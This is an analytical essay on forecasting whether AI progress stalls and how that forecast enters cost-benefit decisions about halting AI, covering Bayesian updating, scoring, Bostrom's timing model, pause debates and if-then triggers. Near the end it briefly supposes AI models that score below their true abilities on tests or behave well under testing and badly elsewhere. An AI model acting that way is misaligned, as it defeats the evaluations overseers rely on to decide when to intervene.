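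Even careful readers can miss a lot in a model like the simulation behind *AI 2027*. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected at length to the simulation's assumptions, including a growth curve for the time horizon that accelerates even on a logarithmic scale. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by someone who had already worked in the code and distrusted that curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but who hadn't noticed how strange it was until reading titotal's article.

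METR's alternative to the AI Futures Model has 8 parameters instead of 33. One parameter in the AI Futures Model controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's version took about 15 hours to build and write up, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is 2032. It draws its inputs independently, so it understates the chance that several will turn out worse than expected at the same time, but a reader can find this flaw in a few minutes because there are only eight inputs.

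For the reference question, a tree is a better starting point than a simulation. A simulation is worth building once the forecaster has decided how the inputs depend on one another, because those decisions affect the answer more than the shape of any single distribution does.

### Updating on news

Suppose that in early 2028 new estimates show that the leading developers' compute grew 2.5x during 2027. The forecaster first judges how likely these estimates would be in each branch. For illustration, the likelihoods might be 10% if the three-year average is near 5x, 50% if it is near 2x, and 20% if it is near 1.4x. The forecaster then applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each branch's probability by its likelihood and rescaling the products to sum to 100%.

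| Compute branch | Before | Likelihood of the news | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 45% | 10% | 4.5% | 17% |
| 2x | 35% | 50% | 17.5% | 67% |
| 1.4x | 20% | 20% | 4% | 15% |

With these new weights, the probability of a slowdown rises from 22% to 31% and the probability of a stall falls from 7% to 5%, because growth of 2.5x is slower than the trend but faster than in the worst branch.

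A forecaster should update much less on a similar number that measures something else, such as Epoch AI's figure of 2.5x a year for newly sold chips. Worldwide chip sales are a weak guide to how much compute the leading developers have, since OpenAI's compute has grown much faster. If the likelihoods were 50%, 60% and 50%, the probability of a slowdown would rise by only one point. The forecaster also already knew this figure when choosing the 45%, 35% and 20%, so shouldn't count it again.

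Updating the weight on dependence takes longer. If compute grows 2.5x in 2027 and AI research adds nothing extra, the ECI should gain about 8 points with full dependence and 10.4 with none. A measured gain of 10.4 would raise the probability of no dependence only from 50% to 56%, because the difference between the two predictions is smaller than the uncertainty in the index. Forecasters could learn much more from experiments that vary compute directly.

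Forecasters can also commit to an update before the news arrives. Superforecasters, for example, put the chance of a threefold acceleration at 8%, rising to 18% if AI succeeded on month-long research projects, in answers that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites. That rise multiplies the odds by about 2.5, which implies that they thought such success was about 2.5 times as likely in futures with the acceleration as in futures without it. If AI does succeed on such projects, anyone can check whether the superforecasters updated as far as they said they would.

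Over the next two years, several results should move the forecast:

| Date | Result | A slowdown becomes more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Chip sales that include Nvidia's new Rubin chips | yearly growth in new capacity drops clearly below 2.5x |
| January 2028 | ECI gain for 2027 | it is near 7 points instead of 14 |
| Early 2028 | Opening of the Cedar Rapids and Hyperion data centres | both are about a year behind schedule |
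| Early 2028 | Compute of each leading developer at the end of 2027 | it grew 2x or less during the year |
| July 2028 | ECI gain over 18 months | it is near 10.5 points instead of 21 |

The developers' own compute is the most useful of the early signs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents a database of estimates for five companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Growth in a single quarter can be misleading. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the Google-designed chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, but nobody expects it to keep doubling every quarter for a year, which would mean 16-fold growth.

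### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecast of 19% would score 0.19², or 0.036, if there is no slowdown, and 0.81², or 0.656, if there is one.

A single score shows very little about skill. Suppose the true chance of a slowdown is 30%, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 10%. There is a 70% chance that no slowdown occurs, and then the worse forecaster gets the better score, 0.01 against 0.09. Over about 60 independent questions of this kind, the better forecaster would come out ahead about 95% of the time, but asking them one after another in three-year windows would take 180 years.

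Short-term questions build a track record sooner. An organiser could ask forecasters to predict the record ECI score every six months, each leading developer's compute every year, and the opening dates of particular data centres. Sixty such questions wouldn't be sixty independent tests, because one investment crash would decide many of them at once. Some should therefore be about outcomes that would differ from one another even in the same boom or crash.

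The short-term questions also need to be informative about the long-term one. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such questions. They interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters about events that would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view would change if it happened or didn't. The team used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is high only if the event is reasonably likely and would change the forecast considerably. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the team's were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms.

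The interviews took a lot of work and covered only eight people. Metaculus hosts a version that takes less work and pairs the extinction question with four of the nearer-term indicators. For each indicator, forecasters estimate the probability of extinction if it occurs and if it doesn't.

The same idea applies to the tree. We can measure a question's value simply, by how much its answer would reduce the expected Brier score on the slowdown forecast. Knowing for certain whether algorithms depend on compute would reduce it by 29%, and knowing which compute branch occurs would reduce it by 25%. Knowing whether AI research will double algorithmic growth would reduce it by only 4%, although that question attracts far more public debate. An organiser with room for ten linked questions should therefore devote most of them to compute and how algorithms respond to it.

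## Using the forecast in a risk-benefit comparison

A government deciding whether to halt AI development has to allow for two futures, one in which progress would have continued and one in which it would have stalled anyway. The simplest comparison needs four numbers:

- s is the chance that, without intervention, progress stalls before AI reaches a dangerous level.
- R is the expected loss that the intervention averts if progress would have continued.
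- B is the benefit that it forgoes in the same case.
- C is the cost that people pay in every case, such as inspections, legal disputes and friction between countries.

R, B and C must be in the same unit, for example money or years of life.

If progress would have continued, intervening gains R − B − C. If progress would have stalled, there is no new danger to avert and no new benefit to lose, so intervening simply costs C. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

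(1 − s)(R − B − C) − s × C = (1 − s)(R − B) − C

Without C, the result would always have the same sign as R − B, so a likely stall would make the decision less important without changing which choice is better. The forecast can change which choice is better only because an intervention incurs C even when it turns out to be unnecessary.

### The break-even probability

When R is larger than B, intervening is worthwhile as long as s is below

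1 − C / (R − B)

If R is smaller than B, intervening is a mistake at any value of s. The next table shows two illustrative cases, which differ only in how much harm the intervention prevents.

| | R | B | C | Gain if s is 9% | Gain if s is 36% | Break-even s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large risk | 10 | 6 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 75% |
| Risk close to benefit | 7.2 | 6 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 17% |

The probability tree gave a 9% to 36% chance of a slowdown, depending on how far algorithms are thought to depend on compute. In the large-risk case, a forecaster could be wrong by 30 percentage points without changing the decision. In the other case, the break-even point of 17% lies inside the range, so two reasonable forecasters could recommend opposite policies.

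The forecast matters most when R − B is only slightly larger than C, but then the gain or loss from intervening is small compared with R and B. In the second case, the gain falls from 0.1 to −0.2, while the harm averted is 7.2. A government in that position would probably learn more from a better estimate of the harm than from a better forecast. If R were 8 instead of 7.2, the break-even point would rise from 17% to 50%.

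### Choosing the right probability

The value of s has to be a counterfactual forecast of whether AI would stall before the dangerous level without intervention. A forecast conditional on no intervention leaves out futures in which rapid progress frightens somebody into acting. The tree's 22% chance of a slowdown can't be used directly as s, because AI can slow down and still become dangerous within three years, or keep its pace and remain below the dangerous level.

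The tree can give a suitable number once the government specifies which capability level it considers dangerous. Suppose danger begins at a certain time horizon, and AI's time horizon is 16 hours at the end of 2026. The table below counts the branches that fail to reach each level by the end of 2029, using the same illustrative inputs and 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon.

| Dangerous time horizon | ECI gain needed | Chance of not reaching it |
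|---|---|---|
| One working week | 7 points | close to 0% |
| One working month | 17 points | 10% |
| One working year | 35 points | 47% |

The same forecast of AI progress can give an s of almost zero or nearly one half, depending on which tasks are considered dangerous. When risk is close to benefit, a halt is worthwhile if month-long tasks are the danger, but not if year-long tasks are. People who disagree about a halt may think they disagree about the pace of AI when they actually have different dangers in mind.

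The middle estimate is fragile, because the branch where compute doubles each year and algorithmic progress slows with it gains 18 points, just enough to pass the monthly level. If that branch fell two points short, s would rise from 10% to about 22%. A government should also match the forecast period to its policy. For a five-year halt, it needs the chance that AI would stay below the dangerous level for five years, which is lower than the chance for three.

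### Overhang, present harms and safety research

The formula treats a stall as permanent, but a stall can end. If progress stalls because researchers run out of ideas, companies may keep building data centres for their existing products. If the world's stock of chips kept growing at its recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, it would be almost 18 times as large after three years. A new method could then draw on all that computing power at once. Such a reserve of unused compute or methods is called an overhang. A stall caused by a lack of money would leave fewer spare chips, though researchers might still accumulate untested ideas.

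A stall shouldn't count towards s if it is likely to end while a halt is still in force, because the halt can then avert the harm that would have followed. If such stalls made up half of a 20% forecast, s would be 10%. But a two-year halt beginning in 2027 can't avert harm that follows a stall ending in 2031, so that stall should still count.

Overhang is also a common argument against deliberately halting AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarises a debate among people worried about AI risk, explains that a short pause in training large models may not slow hardware progress at all. When the pause ended, developers could then make one large jump instead of several smaller steps that would let them find and fix problems along the way.

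The growth account gives a rough size for the jump. If the chip stock grows 2.6-fold a year during a two-year halt, developers can use 6.8 times as much compute afterwards, which is worth about 10 ECI points. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the total is about 21 points. At the trend rate, the index would have risen 28 points in two years without the halt, so between a third and three-quarters of the halt's effect on the index could disappear soon after it ends. The three-quarters figure is probably too high, because a halt would make new methods harder to test and give companies less reason to buy chips.

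A stall doesn't remove the danger from AI that already exists. People could still use current models for fraud or cyberattacks, and companies could keep finding new uses for them. A ban on training new models does little about this, so present harms don't belong in R for such a ban. If an intervention also restricts the use of existing models, the harm it prevents there should be added outside the brackets, because that benefit occurs even in a stall. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a pause can also do harm by lengthening the time the world is exposed to dangers that more advanced AI would have helped to control.

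R also depends on how much safety research people do with the extra time. Safety research could lose its funding during a halt, as it could during a stall, if investors leave the industry. Nora Belrose, who took the anti-pause side in the debate, expected governments to require approval for safety experiments, which would slow the research considerably. Astral Codex Ten adds that researchers make more progress when they have advanced models to study. If a two-year halt produces only one year's worth of safety research, the government should base its estimate of R on one year of research.

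### Effective delay

A halt's effective delay is the time by which it postpones a dangerous capability, which can differ from the length of the halt. Suppose a law bans AI systems above a certain level until the start of 2032 but lets developers prepare for the end of the ban. The law delays such a system by three years if it was due at the start of 2029, but not at all if it was due in 2033. Whitfill and colleagues gave these two dates for AI that completes month-long tasks half the time, the first without a slowdown in compute and the second with one.

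If the two dates are equally likely, the expected delay is a year and a half. Averaging the dates first gives 2031 and wrongly suggests a delay of only one year, because a system arriving after the ban ends is then counted as a negative delay, which cancels part of the delay in the future where the ban worked.

A complete freeze on research works differently because developers have to resume from where they stopped. A freeze from the start of 2027 to the start of 2032 could delay a system due in 2033 by up to five years, minus any time the overhang lets developers recover. The delay would be much shorter if the 2033 forecast already included a stall until 2031.

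Estimates of R and B should use the effective delay, since both the extra safety research and the lost benefits come from the time actually gained. C depends more on how long the law is in force. In the example with equally likely dates, a ban adopted in 2027 needs five years of inspections to produce an expected delay of a year and a half.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He starts with a choice between launching it immediately and never. Without it, he assumes an average remaining life expectancy of 40 years. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. Launching increases life expectancy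 as long as

(1 − risk of failure) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below about 97% is acceptable by this measure. The threshold depends heavily on the length of life after success. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

A more realistic choice is how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Let p be the risk of failure today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400). If people launch after t years, life expectancy is

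(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p × e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the years that follow. The best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln(p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

or zero if this is negative. People should stop waiting when another year of ordinary deaths costs more than another year of safety research gains. The next table applies the formula to several levels of initial risk.

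| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% | Risk at launch after a wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14 years | 69% |
| 5% | none | 9 years | 18 years | 32% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 20% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 3% |

Waits are longest when safety improves at a moderate pace, because waiting is nearly useless if progress is very slow, and most of the work is soon done if it is very fast. Bostrom also finds that discounting future years by 3% a year reduces the gain from a very long life and usually lengthens the wait. For a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, the wait grows from about 9 years to 15. The wait is shorter if life is better after superintelligence, and longer if people are averse to gambling with their lives.

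In a further version, Bostrom separates the time before superintelligence is possible from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then examine it directly and use it in their work, and to slow again after about a year. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the capability quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using it widely.

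### What a stall changes in Bostrom's model

Bostrom assumes that superintelligence becomes possible in 0, 5, 10 or 20 years, with no chance that progress stalls. This omission matters little for the choice of waiting time. In the case with a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, launching at once gives a life expectancy of 700 years, and waiting about 9 years gives 774. Suppose there is a chance s that superintelligence never becomes possible, and that people then live another 40 years whatever they had planned. The advantage of waiting shrinks to (1 − s) × 74 years, but waiting is still better. The model has no equivalent of C, so the chance of a stall can't change the choice.

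Bostrom's late pause also avoids the forecasting problem, because people decide on it after the capability has arrived, when they know that progress didn't stall first. A stall matters more for his advice to hurry beforehand. Spending heavily to speed up AI is wasteful if money can't remove the obstacle, but if money could end the stall, the spending would be worth even more on Bostrom's assumptions.

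C matters for an early pause. Bostrom lists many ways such a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or into military programmes, enforcing the pause might require a powerful system of control, and a temporary ban might become permanent. People might also see an early pause as pointless and refuse a later one that was needed. This last risk would probably be greater in a stall, since the public would see that AI had made little progress elsewhere and conclude there had been nothing to fear.

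### Whose interests count

Critics have objected mainly to what Bostrom leaves out when he values the future. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom notes that the calculation counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work made the welfare of future generations central. It also measures people's welfare and mostly ignores their preferences. Many people would refuse to accept even a small risk of human extinction for a chance of living to 1,000, and many care about descendants who don't exist yet. Haggstrom thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

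Haggstrom also objects that under some of Bostrom's settings, the best choice is to launch immediately even at a 95% risk of catastrophe. In the basic formula, this happens only if waiting reduces the risk by less than about 0.06% a year, which would make safety research practically useless. But the table shows that under less extreme assumptions, the formula also favors launching at a 69% or 32% risk, and most people would find launching at those risks just as unacceptable.

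Bostrom's best reply is already in the paper. He studies one moral perspective separately, says so in the title and introduction, leaves the interests of future generations to later work, and denies that the results alone support any particular policy. It is reasonable to study one part of a hard question at a time. But Haggstrom is right that readers may remember the recommendation without the restriction, especially since the answer depends so much on the choice of perspective. Bostrom notes that in his 2003 work he found that very long delays could be best if they reduce existential risk and the interests of future people count.

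This dispute also affects how much the stall forecast matters. If future generations count fully, R is far larger than B and C, and the break-even value of s is close to 100%. If only present people count and the risk is moderate, B can exceed R, and no value of s justifies a halt. A precise forecast is most useful to people whose views fall between these two.

### Two calculations that disagree about pausing

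Liron Shapira's *Pausing AI is Positive Expected Value* (2024), on LessWrong, counts the value of the whole future and favours a pause. Shapira gives superintelligence a 50% chance of going well if it arrives by 2034, and 70% if a pause delays it until 2100 and gives researchers time to learn how to control it. He values success at $10²⁶ and subtracts 1% for the suffering and deaths during the extra 66 years. He values failure at −$10¹⁸, which is too small to affect the result. His estimate is therefore about $7 × 10²⁵ for pausing, compared with about $5 × 10²⁵ for not pausing.

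Shapira sets the value of a future in which AI never surpasses human intelligence at zero, and he gives that future no probability. Suppose there is a chance s that superintelligence would take until 2100 even without a pause. In that case, pausing and not pausing lead to the same result, so the advantage of pausing is multiplied by 1 − s. No realistic cost C can reverse that advantage. Even $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of the world economy, for 66 years would be billions of times smaller than the expected gain.

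The conclusion is more sensitive to what happens during the pause, and a high enough risk of disaster can reverse it. One commenter objected that civilisation might collapse without greater intelligence. Shapira replied that he expects the world to keep improving until 2100, and that readers could add a chance of disaster but would probably reach the same conclusion. Astral Codex Ten puts the chance of extinction or serious decline within a century without AI at more than 50%. If the chance were 50%, with a constant yearly risk, 37% of futures would fail during the 66-year pause. The chance of a good outcome from pausing would then drop from 70% to about 44%, below the 50% chance without a pause.

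This comparison is too harsh on Shapira because it counts a serious decline as the loss of the whole future, even though such problems would take generations to become critical, according to the blog. A shorter pause is also much easier to justify. Over ten years, the same background risk is about 7%, so the pause would only need to raise the chance of success from 50% to about 54%.

*Guys I might be an e/acc*, another LessWrong post, counts deaths among people alive today. The title refers to effective accelerationism, a movement in favour of faster technological progress. The author expects AGI in 40 years without a pause and in 50 years with a ten-year pause, and thinks that the pause would halve the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. With 60 million deaths a year and a world population of 8 billion, the inputs give these totals:

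| | No pause | Ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths before AGI | 2.4 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Expected deaths from catastrophe | 0.8 billion | 0.4 billion |
| Total | 3.2 billion | 3.4 billion |

On these assumptions, the pause causes a net loss of 200 million lives, and it would have to reduce the risk by at least 7.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. Stating a date for AGI without a pause makes the calculation easy to adjust. If progress would have stalled for six of the ten years anyway, the pause delays AGI by only four years, which leads to 240 million deaths. But safety researchers would have had those six years without a pause too, so pausing reduces the risk by only about two points, which saves 160 million lives. The net loss falls to 80 million lives, so pausing is still worse than not pausing.

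Both posts leave out C, so a stall reduces the stakes in each without changing its recommendation. They reach opposite conclusions because one includes the value of an immense future and the other counts only current lives. Even the post that counts only current lives could support a pause under a different estimate of how pausing affects safety, and neither post has much evidence for that number.

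### Long pauses and financial losses

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate, defined a long pause as restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years beyond when it would have arrived under laissez-faire. This definition already accounts for a stall, since a 15-year ban isn't a long pause if AI would have stalled for ten of those years anyway. But nobody can observe the laissez-faire arrival date, so even after a pause ends, people may disagree about whether it was long.

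Barnett feared that a temporary pause could become indefinite and require harsh international enforcement. He pointed to the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and to rules that nearly ended the construction of nuclear power plants. David Manheim, who supported a pause, found it plausible that restrictions could delay AI by a decade, but doubted that governments would keep a policy everyone agreed was irrelevant. A stall complicates both positions because companies would lose little from a ban while AI wasn't improving. They might not bother to oppose it, and it could still be in force when a new method would have restarted progress.

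In Shapira's calculation, pausing loses its advantage once the chance that the pause becomes permanent exceeds about 28%, assuming a permanent pause is worth nothing.

The blog Bayesian Investor estimated in 2026 how a pause would affect share prices. In its scenario, an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028, making progress five times slower. Regulation then allows half the progress that would have happened without it. In the median case, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, immediately falls by 27.8%, a loss of about $20 trillion. After a year, the loss is still $12.7 trillion.

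Most of the $20 trillion belongs in B rather than C, because it is the expected value of AI products that companies would no longer be able to sell. If AI was going to stall anyway, shareholders would have lost much of that money without a pause. The best candidate for C in these figures is the temporary damage to companies outside AI. Their value falls by $4.2 trillion at first, as frightened investors sell, but the loss after a year is about $0.2 trillion.

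The estimate also assumes that, without a pause, AI revenue rises from $930 billion in 2027 to about $200 trillion in 2040. From 2028 to 2040, the pause and the later regulation reduce revenue by about $543 trillion before discounting. Less than 1% of that loss occurs during the two-year pause. A stall in the 2030s would therefore remove most of the loss attributed to the pause.

Bayesian Investor does test slower growth in available compute. With growth of 40% a year, the rate in the slowest branch of the probability tree, the S&P 500 still falls by 24.1%. But this test changes only one input and leaves the forecast of an AI-driven economy largely unchanged. The best defence of the blog's estimate is that it predicts how a market expecting rapid growth would react, and the blog describes some of its assumptions as arbitrary. For that purpose, investors' beliefs matter more than whether AI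 progress would actually have stalled, but a government weighing what society would lose from a pause needs to know how likely a stall would be without one.

### Preparing now and halting later

Since s matters only because of C, a government can rely less on the forecast by postponing C. It can pay a small amount now for inspectors, tests and legal powers, and agree in advance on a measured result, the trigger, that will start the halt. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calls such promises if-then commitments. For example, if a model can help an amateur build a biological weapon, its developer must delay it until certain protections are in place.

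Let K be the cost of preparing and f the chance that the trigger fires too late or not at all. If a missed trigger means that no halt takes place, the gain is

(1 − s)(1 − f)(R − B − C) − K

The next table uses the large-risk case (R 10, B 6, C 1) and a preparation cost of 0.1.

| Chance of a stall | Halt now | Trigger that always works | Trigger that fails 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
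| 20% | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 80% | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If the trigger always works, preparing is worthwhile unless the chance of a stall exceeds 97%, compared with 75% for an immediate halt. When risk is close to benefit, the limit is 50% for the trigger and 17% for an immediate halt. The forecasts range from 9% to 36%, all below 50%, so the two forecasters who disagreed about halting now could both support a trigger.

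The table also shows how reliable the trigger must be to do better than halting immediately. With a 20% chance of a stall, it must fail less than about 4% of the time. With a 50% chance, it can fail up to about 27% of the time. People who are almost certain that AI will keep advancing therefore have good reason to distrust triggers, while people who think a stall is quite likely should prefer even an imperfect one.

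A trigger could come too late in several ways. Developers may use a dangerous model internally before outsiders can test it. A model might also behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, or AI research could speed up so much that a year's expected progress takes a few months. Astral Codex Ten describes the same difficulty with the "surgical pause", a short pause just before AI becomes dangerous, because nobody may know when that moment has come.

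The usual reply is to set the trigger well below the dangerous level and to test models during training. If a government needs six months to start a halt, it needs a margin of 7 ECI points at the trend rate, or 14 points if progress is twice as fast. A wider margin causes more false alarms. Suppose the dangerous level is the ability to do year-long tasks, and the trigger is 14 points below it. In the probability tree, about a quarter of futures pass the trigger but don't reach the dangerous level by the end of 2029. In those futures, the government would have imposed a halt that may have been unnecessary, though this would happen less often than if it had halted at once.

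This reply works for dangers that develop gradually and that tests can measure. It is much weaker if a model can score below its true abilities on those tests, or if the necessary margin would put the trigger below the abilities of today's models. In those cases, we still have to decide whether to halt now, even if we prepare for a later halt.

### The value of keeping both choices open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that a choice that can't be undone has a hidden drawback if people expect to learn more later. They were writing about decisions such as building on wild land, which a government can put off until next year but can't reverse if the land turns out to have been more valuable than expected.

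Suppose a government is deciding whether to release a powerful AI system. Release is irreversible and equally likely to gain 10 or lose 8. The expected gain is 1, so releasing the system now is better than never releasing it. But suppose a year of testing would reveal which outcome to expect, and the delay would lose 1 whether or not the system is then released. The government would release it only in the good case, so the expected gain from waiting is half of 10, minus 1, which is 4. Waiting is better than releasing now by 3, even though releasing now has a positive expected gain.

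The extra value comes entirely from what people learn. If the tests revealed nothing, waiting would only reduce the value by 1. Similarly, in Bostrom's version with safety tests, the best policy is to launch early if a system passes and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than set a fixed date. The value of learning is also a reason to pause when researchers have an advanced system to examine, since they might learn less from an earlier pause.

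Arrow and Fisher's argument supports a halt only if the halt is easier to undo than the development it prevents. If Barnett is right that a pause could become permanent, a halt is also partly irreversible, so there is value in waiting before starting one. A law that expires unless legislators renew it would keep both choices open more reliably. However, a known end date gives companies a reason to stockpile chips and prepare large training runs for the first day after the halt, which increases the overhang.
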